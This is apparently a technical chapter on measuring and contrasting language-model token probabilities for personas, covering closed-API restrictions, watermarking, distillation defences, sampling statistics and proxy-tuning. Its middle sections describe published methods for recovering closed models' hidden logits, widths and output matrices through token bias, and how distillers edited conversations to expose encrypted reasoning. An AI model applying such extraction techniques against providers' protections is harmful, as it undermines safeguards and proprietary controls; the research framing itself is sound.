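*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) applies this approach to a general skill, instruction-following. It generates examples by contrasting a post-trained model with its pre-trained version. Because the examples are text, developers can use them to train models of a different size or architecture.

Synthetic examples can replace human ones for training a classifier, with somewhat worse results. Bui and colleagues trained a small classifier on 5,000 texts from their mixture and tested it on human-written text. It scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The same classifier scored between 0.88 and 0.92 when trained on human text.

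The Dr. Rodriguez problem also applies to fine-tuning, which can teach a model the accidental habits in its examples along with the intended persona. Contrastive decoding may have exaggerated those habits. Before training, it makes sense to search the examples for names, figures and phrases that recur without a reason. Variety also needs checking, since Shao and colleagues' model produced much less varied output after training on contrastively rewritten text.

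### Choosing a method

| Situation | Better choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model already plays the persona well when told to | Plain prompt | One run per token, and no access to logits |
| The prompt shifts the probabilities, but the default answer still wins | Contrast between two prompts | It amplifies a shift that is already there |
| A developer suspects that training had rare side effects | Contrast between the models before and after | Far fewer samples for each case found |
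| The weights are available and one trait must hold through many long replies | Steering, preferably with a trained vector | One run per token once the vector exists |
| The persona will write many thousands of replies, and good examples exist | Fine-tuning | The main cost comes only once |
| The answers must match a population | Several plain persona prompts, in proportions fitted to human data | A contrast would distort the proportions |

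Sampling is pointless when a question has one best answer, the model already ranks it first, and the user will read only one reply. If a user asks a model in its default role for the melting point of iron, sampling can at best give the same answer as greedy decoding. Drawing many answers can still help with a hard problem if the user keeps the most common one, as O'Brien and Lewis did with arithmetic. The samples are then useful only for finding the best answer, and their spread has no value of its own.

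## What closed models let a user see

Contrasting two prompts requires next-token probabilities, and steering requires the weights. Providers of closed models withhold the weights, and what else a user can see or set varies by provider and model.

OpenAI lists its controls in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main interfaces. Anthropic describes its own in Anthropic's *Thinking* and in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Anthropic's Claude models. In late November 2026 the two companies documented the following:

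| Control | OpenAI (Chat Completions) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | For each token drawn, plus up to 20 alternatives | The compatibility layer ignores the request and returns an empty field |
| Token bias | From −100 to 100, added to a token's logit | The compatibility layer ignores it |
| Temperature | From 0 to 2 | Fixed on Opus 4.7 and later models |
| Starting the model's reply | No documented option | Rejected by Claude 4.6 and later models |
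| Turning reasoning off | A setting of "none", on models that support it | Impossible on Opus 5.5 and all Fable models; possible on Sonnet 5, and on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort settings |
| Seeing the reasoning | A count of the tokens used | A summary or nothing |

OpenAI's column shows what the interface can accept, but the company warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Its latest model may therefore not return any alternatives, even though the interface allows up to 20. Users who move a program from OpenAI to Claude may also wrongly assume that all its options still work, because the compatibility layer ignores most unsupported options without returning an error.

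### Scores and token bias

Without logprobs, a contrast has no inputs, because a finished answer contains only the tokens that the model happened to draw.

A list of 20 alternatives allows only a partial comparison of a word's probabilities under two prompts. Suppose a word has probability 0.05 under a child's prompt and is missing from the assistant's list, where the twentieth entry has probability 0.001. The word's probability under the assistant is then at most 0.001, so the ratio is at least 50, but it could also be 5,000. At β = 0.5, the contrast would multiply the word's probability by about 7 if the ratio is 50 and by about 71 if it is 5,000. Liu and colleagues had 100 logprobs per position when they adjusted GPT-3 Ada in 2021.

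Token bias is a cruder control that applies the same adjustment to a token at every position of the answer. OpenAI adds the user's number to the token's logit before sampling, so a bias of 2 multiplies the token's odds against any unbiased token by e², or about 7.4. Because the adjustment is constant, it can serve as a baseline for a contrast, but token bias isn't available through Claude's compatibility layer.

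### A fixed temperature and a missing one per cent

In April 2026, with Opus 4.7, Anthropic stopped accepting any temperature other than the default. Starting with the API version released on 21 October, requests to any Claude model fail if they include a temperature setting, even the default.

This rule matters little to someone who wants to sample from a model's own distribution, since the default temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. But users can no longer use greedy decoding or run the matched-temperature baseline. Anthropic documents the rule but not its effect on people who relied on the old setting. The only evidence of that effect is anecdotal. In a developers' forum thread, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one user asked how to replace temperature 0 in applications that needed nearly repeatable output.

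The same Claude models also fix top_p, a less visible setting that matters more for rare behaviour. It is the share of probability that nucleus sampling keeps, and it is set to 0.99. In the invented table for the melting point of iron, the assistant's four most likely tokens add up to 0.99. The word " really", with a probability of 0.002, would therefore never appear after "Iron melts at", however many answers were sampled. Its measured frequency would be zero, so a contrast that divided by it would have no finite value.

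The cut is small at any one token, but it applies at every token. If it removed the full 1% each time, only about one in twenty 300-token answers from the uncut distribution could also come from the cut one. The actual loss is usually smaller, because the last token the sampler keeps tends to take the total above 99%. Still, if a hostile character's first distinctive word has a probability of one in 10,000, the cut may remove that word, and then no number of samples would produce the character at that point.

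### Starting the model's reply

Some interfaces let the user write the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Anthropic calls this prefill. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended it for enforcing output formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject it.

Prefill lets a researcher see what a model writes next after "Iron melts at" under two different prompts. Without it, the researcher has to wait for the model to write those words on its own. If it does so in 2% of answers under the assistant's prompt and 0.1% under the child's, then 1,000 answers from each give about 20 observations for the assistant and about one for the child.

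The loss is worse for contrastive decoding itself, because it has to append each chosen token to both texts. If the software can't append anything to the model's reply, the procedure ends after the first token, even with perfect logprobs.

### An average over hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer. The model restates the question, tries approaches and checks results, and the user pays for those tokens even if the interface doesn't show them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Extended thinking*. For the Claude 4 models, the interface returned summaries instead. Today no setting returns the original text. A different model writes the summaries, and most recent Claude models omit them unless the user asks for them.

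Write x for the prompt, r for the hidden reasoning and y for the visible answer. The probability of the answer is then

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

The sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write, including an empty one, since Claude can skip thinking on simple requests. Users can estimate the left-hand side by sampling repeatedly, but nobody outside the company sees the two factors on the right.

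Suppose a model is told to be a six-year-old and asked for the melting point of iron. In 60% of runs its reasoning concludes that it should stay in character, and in 40% that it should give the correct figure. The visible answer avoids the figure with probability 0.95 after the first conclusion and 0.05 after the second. Overall, that makes

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

The 0.59 is a rate across runs, not the probability of any single run. A model that did no reasoning but avoided the figure 59% of the time would produce the same counts, so the counts can't show whether the persona prompt changed the model's conclusion or only its wording. These two effects are as hard to separate as the weights and components of a persona mixture, and for the same reason.

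The weights also shift as the answer grows. Once the visible text has omitted the figure, the probability that the reasoning ended in a decision to stay in character rises from 0.60 to 0.97 (0.57 / 0.59). The next visible token's probabilities are then averaged over reasoning texts with these new weights.

Logprobs would not solve this, because they would describe only one run, with one reasoning text. If the default assistant avoids the figure with probability 0.02 in every run, comparing it with a single run of the child gives a ratio of 47.5 or 2.5, depending on what the child's hidden reasoning concluded, while the ratio of the average probabilities across runs is 29.5. A contrast also requires the two texts to be identical apart from the persona, and two hidden lines of reasoning will almost never match.

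Where a model allows it, turning reasoning off reduces the sum to one term. The result then describes the model in that mode, and a persona that holds when the model answers immediately may not hold after long reasoning, or vice versa. On Sonnet 5.5, the lowest setting turns off the reasoning before the answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls.

Hidden reasoning also makes each sample more expensive. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The output tokens for ten thousand one-token answers would cost 20 cents, or about $100 with 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer.

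### Watermarks and repeated samples

Since August 2026, EU rules have required AI providers to mark generated content, and Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2.

The watermark changes where the randomness in sampling comes from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise settle choices such as whether "overcast" or "grey" follows "The weather today was cold and". Someone with the key can later check whether a long text fits those choices. The watermark has no effect where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =". The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Raschka's *Claude text watermarking* explains that the key and recent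 tokens produce a seed, which is used to score each candidate token, and the sampler favours candidates with good scores.

A simplified version shows how this can affect word frequencies. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The sampler draws two candidates from these probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine each word's score, which is either 0 or 1. The sampler then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

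| Scores in this context | Share of contexts | Probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| "overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 1/4 | 0.84 |
| Equal | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| "overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 1/4 | 0.36 |

Averaged over many contexts, "overcast" still appears 60% of the time, which fits Anthropic's statement that the watermark does not always favour one word. But a researcher who sends one prompt 10,000 times gets the same context at the start of every reply. If the key also stays the same, so do the scores there, and the frequency of "overcast" might settle at 84%. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of the watermarked distribution, not the original one.

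Comparing two personas doesn't cancel the watermark's effect. If a second persona gives "overcast" a probability of 0.3 without the watermark, the odds of the word are 3.5 times as high for the first. With the scores in the top row, the second persona's probability becomes 0.51 and the ratio of the odds rises to 5.0, so the watermark has exaggerated the difference between the personas.

A provider can prevent this in at least two ways. It can sample normally whenever the same preceding words appeared in an earlier reply, which requires keeping a record of those words. It can also change the key from one reply to the next, which gives the detector more keys to test. Basing the scores on a longer stretch of preceding text would help later in an answer, where samples have diverged, but not at the first token, where all samples share the same prompt. It would also make the watermark easier to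 damage by editing.

In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how its version of the watermark treats repeated prompts. The company reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind's comparison of user ratings for Gemini with and without the watermark, which found no statistically significant difference. Those tests measure quality, which can be the same whether "overcast" appears 60% or 84% of the time.

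### Distillation

Anthropic says it hides and protects its models' reasoning mainly to guard against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is useful for distillation because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Logprobs are useful too, because they give the student model the probabilities of words the teacher didn't use as well as the token it sampled. In the past, researchers have also used such outputs to recover parts of closed models' logits.

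Anthropic argues that a model trained by distillation can acquire dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or developing weapons, without the original model's safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in not training its competitors. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, laboratories barred from using Claude buy access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. These are Anthropic's own findings, but they help explain why the company restricts the interface for everyone instead of only banning accounts.

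The clearest example is the preserved-thinking rule of 2026. Claude returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, and the user's software sends that block back with the next message so that the model can continue from that reasoning. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* states that distillers commonly altered earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal the block's contents. The interface now checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages have not changed since the model produced the reasoning. If any have, it rejects the request, unless the user has chosen to have the reasoning removed, in which case the model continues without it.

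Anthropic introduced the check with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, for newly created accounts. It extended the check to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which launched on 9 November. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. Anthropic's second reason for this restriction is that reasoning can contain private information that someone reading a shared transcript would not know was there.

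Concern about distillation explains the limits on reasoning and logprobs better than it explains the fixed temperature, since a distiller can learn a great deal from ordinary samples at temperature 1. Fixed sampling settings may make a watermark more dependable, but it is a guess that providers fix them for that reason. Contrasts can also strengthen unwanted behaviour, so providers have a safety reason to be careful with the access that contrasts need.

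### The cost to researchers

The preserved-thinking rule blocks an experiment that would help with the hidden sum. To learn whether a persona affects the answer through the reasoning or through the wording, a researcher would keep the reasoning fixed, change the persona prompt and see whether the answer changes. The check treats a changed system prompt like any other edit. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the aim is to stop reasoning produced under one set of instructions from being replayed under another, which is what the experiment requires. The rule is less of a problem for ordinary applications, because Anthropic offers ways to add instructions or tools partway through a conversation without editing what came before.

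Users can't rely on asking the model to explain itself instead, because several recent Claude models may refuse requests to put their internal reasoning in the visible reply. Anthropic has charged for such refusals since 24 September, saying that few of them are mistaken. Personas who think aloud are common in fiction and in studies of reasoning, and it isn't clear how often the filter would mistake such a persona for an attempt to extract the model's reasoning.

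Results on closed models are also hard to repeat. OpenAI has deprecated its seed option, which was meant to return the same answer to the same request but never guaranteed it. Users can't request several answers at once from newer OpenAI models, so each sample takes a separate request. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August, though researchers can apply to keep using it. A persona's measured frequencies apply only to the model and interface rules used to measure them, and few outsiders can check them after the model is shut down.

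## Estimating a closed model's distribution from outside

In early 2024, outsiders could reconstruct complete next-token distributions from several closed models whose interfaces reported only a few logprobs. OpenAI and Google have since changed those interfaces. If a model returns only text, the remaining way to estimate its distribution is to send the same prompt many times and count the results. Counting works well for common answers but poorly for rare words, which often matter most in a contrast.

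### How a token bias exposed the hidden logits

In early 2024, model interfaces typically reported logprobs for the five most likely tokens. They also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and the reported logprobs reflected that bias. A large enough bias would lift even a token ranked 40,000th into the top five.

The bias also changes the sum in the softmax, so the reported logprob is not simply the original one plus the bias. But every token at that position shares the same sum, which cancels when one logprob is subtracted from another. If R is the most likely token without any bias, and token i receives a bias b, then

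zᵢ − z_R = logprob(i) − logprob(R) − b

For example, suppose that with a bias of 15 on token i, the interface returns log probabilities of −0.05 for token i and −3.05 for R. The difference is 3, and subtracting the bias leaves −12. Without the bias, token i is therefore e⁻¹², or about six millionths, as likely as R. Applying the softmax to every token's difference from R gives the whole distribution.

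Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated how many calls this would take for a model with 100,000 tokens:

| Conditions | Calls per complete distribution |
|---|---|
| Five logprobs and a bias | 20,000 |
| The same, with a formula less sensitive to rounding | 25,000 |
| The same, if identical requests return one of four slightly different distributions | 133,000 |
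| A bias but no logprobs | 800,000 |

They put the price of 4,096 complete distributions at $410 for the method with 20,000 calls, or about ten cents each. The third row reflects their observation that OpenAI's interface did not always return the same probabilities for the same request.

Recovery in the last row is possible because the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one equals the gap between its logit and R's. Withholding logprobs therefore increased the number of calls needed but did not prevent recovery. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a more efficient method that averaged 3.7 calls per logit without logprobs, or about 370,000 calls for the same vocabulary.

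### The rank of the output matrix

A complete distribution has 100,000 probabilities, but they can't vary independently. The model computes every logit by multiplying the same d final activations by the output matrix, so those d numbers determine the whole distribution.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, one final activation, h, and an output matrix with rows 2, 1 and −1. The logits are then 2h, h and −h. If the first logit exceeds the third by 6, h must be 2, so the logits are 4, 2 and −2, and that one measured difference is enough to calculate the whole distribution.

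In a real model, the possible logit vectors form a space whose dimension is the rank of the output matrix, or the number of its linearly independent columns. The rank can't exceed d, the number of final activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 final activations, each logit vector has 100,000 entries, but the space has at most 4,096 dimensions.

Anyone who has collected d independent distributions can write every later one as a combination of them. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a new distribution would then need about 800 calls instead of 20,000. Collecting the first d would take about 82 million calls, so the method is worthwhile only for someone who needs many thousands of distributions or can use a collection that others have shared.

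The dimension also reveals the model's width, d. Each new distribution adds a dimension until there are d, and later distributions add none.

A persona prompt changes the final activations but not the output matrix, so the logits for every persona of one model lie in the same space. Before the cutoff, a contrast between two prompts also stays in that space, because it only adds and subtracts multiples of their logits. The space can therefore identify the model but not which persona it is using. According to Finlayson and colleagues, if the logits change while the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

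### The 2024 results

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

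Finding the width took fewer than 2 million calls for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate the model's width. The dimension of the space these distributions spanned stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, because corrupted outputs could only have made the measured dimension too high. The guess is plausible, but no published figure confirms it.

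The output matrix can be recovered from logits only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, because multiplying the final activations by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by its inverse, leaves the logits unchanged. The output matrix is also only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, which compute the activations that distinguish one persona from another. For studying personas, the recovered distributions were more useful than the recovered weights.

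After the researchers disclosed their results, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make such recovery harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, including removing the token bias, refusing requests that combine it with logprobs, and adding noise to the logits. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no recovery method that worked without a token bias, but they hoped providers would keep the access so that customers could check for unannounced model changes.

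OpenAI's interface had already stopped returning logprobs for user-supplied text in 2023. With those logprobs, a researcher could have put a finished answer after each of two persona prompts and found its probability under each, using one call per prompt. Researchers need these probabilities to compute the importance weights and likelihood ratios for whole answers.

### Low rank across prompts

The output matrix limits the logits at a single position. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses a broader regularity, in a table of logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each combination of continuation and next token. If this table has low rank, a new prompt's logits are a weighted sum of the logits already measured for a few well-chosen prompts.

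The paper gives a learning algorithm, with a proof, for models whose logit table has approximately low rank. In principle, such an algorithm could reproduce a model's behaviour under many prompts after measuring only some of them. But it assumes an approximate logit oracle, a source that returns nearly correct logits on request. A user who receives only text would first have to estimate those logits by sampling.

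### How many samples a probability needs

Suppose a word has probability p and a researcher draws n independent samples. The observed frequency will differ from p by chance, and the typical size of the error relative to p is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np) for small p

Since np is the expected number of times the word appears, an error of 10% requires about 100 appearances. Rare words therefore need far more samples:

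| True probability | Samples for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | about 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million |

Halving the error in an estimated probability takes four times as many samples. If a word never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability is likely below 0.003, but it could be a thousand times smaller than that.

A model's distribution is much easier to estimate on questions with a few fixed answers. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) needed such estimates for a method of detecting students who copy from AI assistants. They subtly changed the images in multiple-choice questions so that assistants would tend to choose a particular wrong answer, then repeated each question to estimate how often closed Claude, Gemini and GPT models chose it. They used a conservative lower bound instead of the observed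 frequency, to avoid overstating how reliably an assistant gave the planted answer. For example, if an assistant chose it in 80 of 100 runs, a 95% lower bound would be about 0.73.

Estimating probabilities throughout a long answer is a different matter. For an answer of 200 tokens under two personas, with 100,000 samples at each position, the total is

200 × 2 × 100,000 = 40 million samples

This also requires an interface that can continue from the same partial answer every time, which recent Claude models don't allow.

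The price of sampling depends heavily on the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices as $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 40 million one-token outputs would cost $64. If each output required an average of 200 input tokens, the input would cost another $3,200. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so 500 tokens of hidden reasoning per sample would add $400,000.

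### Rare words in a log ratio

A contrast needs the ratio of two probabilities, and each has its own sampling error. If a token has probability p under the target prompt and q under the contrast prompt, the typical error of the estimated log ratio is approximately

√((1 − p) / (np) + (1 − q) / (nq))

The smaller probability contributes most of the error. The invented probabilities for the melting point of iron show how much this varies from token to token, with 1,000 samples from each prompt:

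| Next token | Six-year-old | Default assistant | True ratio | Typical error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " 1" | 0.40 | 0.620 | 0.65 | 5% |
| " about" | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 10% |
| " approximately" | 0.02 | 0.150 | 0.13 | 23% |
| " a" | 0.15 | 0.020 | 7.5 | 23% |
| " really" | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 | a factor of 2 |

The token that best distinguishes the child from the assistant has by far the largest error. In 1,000 samples from the assistant, " really" should appear about twice. If it appears once, the estimated ratio is about 200, and if it appears four times, about 50. In about one experiment in seven it never appears, and the estimated ratio is infinite.

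A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant to every count, but the resulting ratio then depends largely on the constant. If " really" appears 200 times for the child persona and never for the assistant, adding 1 to both counts gives a ratio of 201, while adding 0.1 gives 2,001.

The plausibility cutoff makes it easier to estimate target probabilities, but not contrast probabilities. With α = 0.1 and a most likely token at 0.40, every surviving token has a target probability of at least 0.04. About 2,400 samples are enough to estimate such a probability within 10%. The contrast probability has no lower limit, and the words most typical of a persona are often extremely rare without its prompt.

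Errors in the estimated ratio matter less when the contrast is weak, because the formula raises the ratio to the power β. If the estimate is twice the true ratio, the token gets about 1.4 times the weight it should at β = 0.5, compared with twice the weight at β = 1.

Errors also accumulate over an answer. Suppose each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.001 under both prompts, and the researcher has paid for the 40 million samples. Each log ratio then has a typical error of 0.14. With independent errors, the sum of the 200 log ratios has a typical error of about 2, so the estimated ratio for the whole answer could easily be wrong by a factor of e², or about 7. This is a pessimistic case because most tokens in a normal answer are much more likely than 0.001, but a few very rare words can still dominate the result.

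### Ranking with only a few samples

Some questions can be answered with far fewer samples because they depend only on the order of the probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted to determine whether one model was derived from another. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than older ones. If a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to texts that came later in another model's training, that is evidence that it was derived from that model.

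Their main version of the test uses those probabilities directly. For interfaces that return only text, they tried estimating them by sampling from OLMo-7B, an open model whose true probabilities they could check. They gave the model the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million passages from its training data, and estimated the probability of the correct next token as the share of samples in which the model produced it.

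| Samples per passage | Correlation between estimated and true rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the passages were in exactly the same order. Even the single sample gave a statistically significant result in the test for a connection between models.

A single sample is nearly useless for estimating a probability, since it can only be 0 or 1, but it can often show which of two probabilities is higher. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 after one passage and 0.01 after another, one sample from each will rank the passages correctly 89% of the time, tie them 11% of the time and reverse them 0.1% of the time. Many passages differ this much, and with millions of them the remaining errors tend to average out.

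Ranking becomes difficult when both probabilities are small. If they are 0.002 and 0.001, 16 samples from each will contain neither token about 95% of the time. The high correlations for OLMo therefore don't mean that 16 samples can estimate the ratio of a rare word's probabilities under two persona prompts.

Contrastive decoding also requires the ratio between two probabilities, not just their order. If we know only that " really" is more likely for the child than for the assistant, we can't tell whether to multiply its probability by 2 or by 10. A ranking can help us choose the persona prompt that brings out a behaviour most strongly, or the question that best separates two personas, but we can't compute the contrasted distribution from it.

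### Estimating words from text alone

In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) used sampling to find out whether a text was in a model's training data. They estimated probabilities for words instead of tokens, because outsiders may not know how a closed model splits text. For each word in a passage, they gave the model the preceding words, sampled several continuations and kept only the first word of each.

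With 100 samples, a word whose probability is 0.001 appears at all less than 10% of the time. To avoid so many zeros, Niu and colleagues also gave partial credit to words with similar meanings. A separate model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures their similarity. A sampled word w adds the following amount to the count for the target word x:

exp((cosine(x, w) − 1) / τ)

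An exact match adds 1. The setting τ controls how quickly the credit declines for less similar words, and values around 0.2 worked well.

The method then compares the passage's average log-probability after two different introductions, one made of texts from the training data and one made of other texts. This is a contrast between two prompts that uses only sampled words. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the measure of success was the chance that a training text would score higher than another text, for which random guessing gives 50%:

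| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Partial credit, no introductions | 58.7% |
| Exact matches, contrasting introductions | 79.0% |
| Partial credit, contrasting introductions | 85.3% |

Niu and colleagues also tested three closed models with only ten samples per word. The success rate was 66.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 78.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91.0% on GPT-5-Chat. Text sampled from a closed model can therefore provide a useful contrast signal.

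The contrast depended heavily on the introductions. When 6 of the 14 texts in them were mislabeled, success on Pythia fell to 48.7%. A persona contrast carries the same risk if its example texts don't really represent the persona.

High detection rates do not show that the estimated probabilities are accurate, and partial credit distorts them. Suppose a model produces "very" 80 times and "really" 20 times in 100 samples, and the cosine between the two words is 0.8. With τ = 0.2, each appearance of one word adds 0.37 to the count for the other. The estimates become 0.87 for "very" and 0.49 for "really", which add up to 1.36. Dividing by the total would make them add up to 1, but "really" would still get 36% instead of 20%. The method therefore blurs differences between near-synonyms, which matters for personas because a preference for "really" over "very" may be what distinguishes a child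 from an assistant.

Continuing a text also differs from answering in character. Niu and colleagues instructed the closed models to give the next word. The resulting frequencies describe how a model responds to that instruction, and may not match its probabilities at the same point in its own reply.

### Asking for the probabilities

Asking a model, "What is the probability that your next word would be 'really'?" would take far less work, but an answer such as "20%" may not match the probability the network computes for "really" in the original context. The answer is generated text, drawn from the next-token distribution that follows the question. A persona prompt adds another problem, since a model convincingly playing a six-year-old would not give reliable percentages.

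The closest experimental evidence comes from *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), which gave Llama-3.1-70B sets of 100 coin flips and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated probability. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities when ordinary software had generated the flips. But when the model had to generate flips itself, they often did not fit the probability it had been given.

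Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch at 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 separate requests for each. The average error was 25 percentage points with one wording of the instruction and 12 with the best of four wordings. A perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points by chance. Asking for longer reasoning before each flip did not reliably help across the models they tested.

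They had more success with a verbal form of rejection sampling. Ordinary software flipped a coin, and the model accepted or rejected the result based on descriptions of the coin the software had used and the coin the model was supposed to imitate. This lowered Llama's error from 20 points to 6, averaged over the four wordings. But the prompt had to state the desired probability, which is the number an outsider wants to discover.

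These experiments tested probabilities stated in a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can report its own probabilities. They show that a model can handle a description of a distribution well and still sample from a different one. The probabilities a model reports might suggest which words to look for, but measuring how often it uses them still requires repeated sampling.

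### What a perfect estimate would measure

With unlimited samples, the observed frequencies would converge on the model's behaviour under that prompt, including the effects of hidden instructions, fixed sampling settings and any watermark, but not on the distribution of a persona inside the model. In the example with G and H, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.34 under H's prompt, while H's own probability is 0.20. More samples would estimate the 0.34 more precisely, but no number of samples from that prompt could identify the 0.20, because different mixtures can produce the same output.

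## Working without the closed model's probabilities

A user who can't measure a closed model's probabilities can use open models' probabilities in place of some or all of them. If the closed model's interface returns only text, open models can help choose among finished answers. If it also returns logprobs, open models can adjust the closed model's predictions as it generates text.

### Choosing among finished answers

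With text alone, the procedure has three steps:

1. Give the closed model a persona prompt that its provider permits, and sample several complete answers.
2. Compute each answer's log-probability under two open models. One serves as the target and writes like the persona, perhaps after fine-tuning on the persona's text. The other serves as the contrast and writes like a default assistant.
3. Subtract the contrast's log-probability from the target's, and choose the answer with the largest difference.

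Open models can score text they did not write, because the user can append any answer to the prompt and read the probability of each token. The closed model's vocabulary doesn't matter, since each open model splits the text into its own tokens.

Suppose a closed model playing a six-year-old gives these four answers about the melting point of iron. The log-probabilities are invented:

| Answer | Target | Contrast | Difference |
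|---|---|---|---|
| "Iron melts at 1,538 degrees Celsius." | −15 | −9 | −6 |
| "Iron melts at about 1,500 degrees." | −16 | −13 | −3 |
| "You need a really, really hot fire!" | −17 | −21 | 4 |
| "It melts at 1,538 degrees, which is super hot!" | −19 | −20 | 1 |

The answer about the fire ranks first. The textbook answer, which is short and fairly likely for almost any writer, would have ranked first by the target alone.

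Always taking the winner gives one good answer but no distribution. To get a distribution, the software can draw many answers and choose among them with probability proportional to exp(β × difference). With enough samples, the chosen answers follow

P_closed(y | x) × (P_target(y | x) / P_contrast(y | x))^β

The method does not require the value of the first factor, because the closed model's samples already occur at the right rates. At β = 0.5, the answer about the fire has a 79% chance of being selected and "super hot" has an 18% chance. But the effective sample size of the four answers is only 1.5, so a useful estimate would need many more answers.

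Choosing among a closed model's samples can't produce an answer the model never generates. Picking one of n samples can make any kind of answer at most n times more common. If the model gives a childlike answer once in 1,000 replies, a set of four samples will include one 0.4% of the time, and a set of 100 about 10% of the time. Contrasting logits can raise the rate much further because it changes each token's probability before sampling.

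The open models' probabilities also determine what counts as childlike. If the target model's six-year-old persona constantly says "really, really", text containing that phrase will rank higher, even if the closed model's six-year-old talks differently.

### Proxy-tuning

Logprobs let the software intervene before an answer is finished. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tuned a small open model and added the resulting change in its logits to those of a large model:

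score(i) = z_large(i) + z_small, tuned(i) − z_small, untuned(i)

This is the three-way formula from *DExperts* at β = 1. For a persona, the small model would learn from the persona's text, and the large model would supply knowledge and fluency.

The main tests used open Llama 2 models, with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions as the small pair. The percentages for the largest model were:

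| Model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | School arithmetic solved | Toxic replies | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat model | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the chat model, averaged over these tests and a multiple-choice one. The small chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap by the same measure, so proxy-tuning improved on it by only about 12 percentage points. In arithmetic, where the large model had most to contribute, proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

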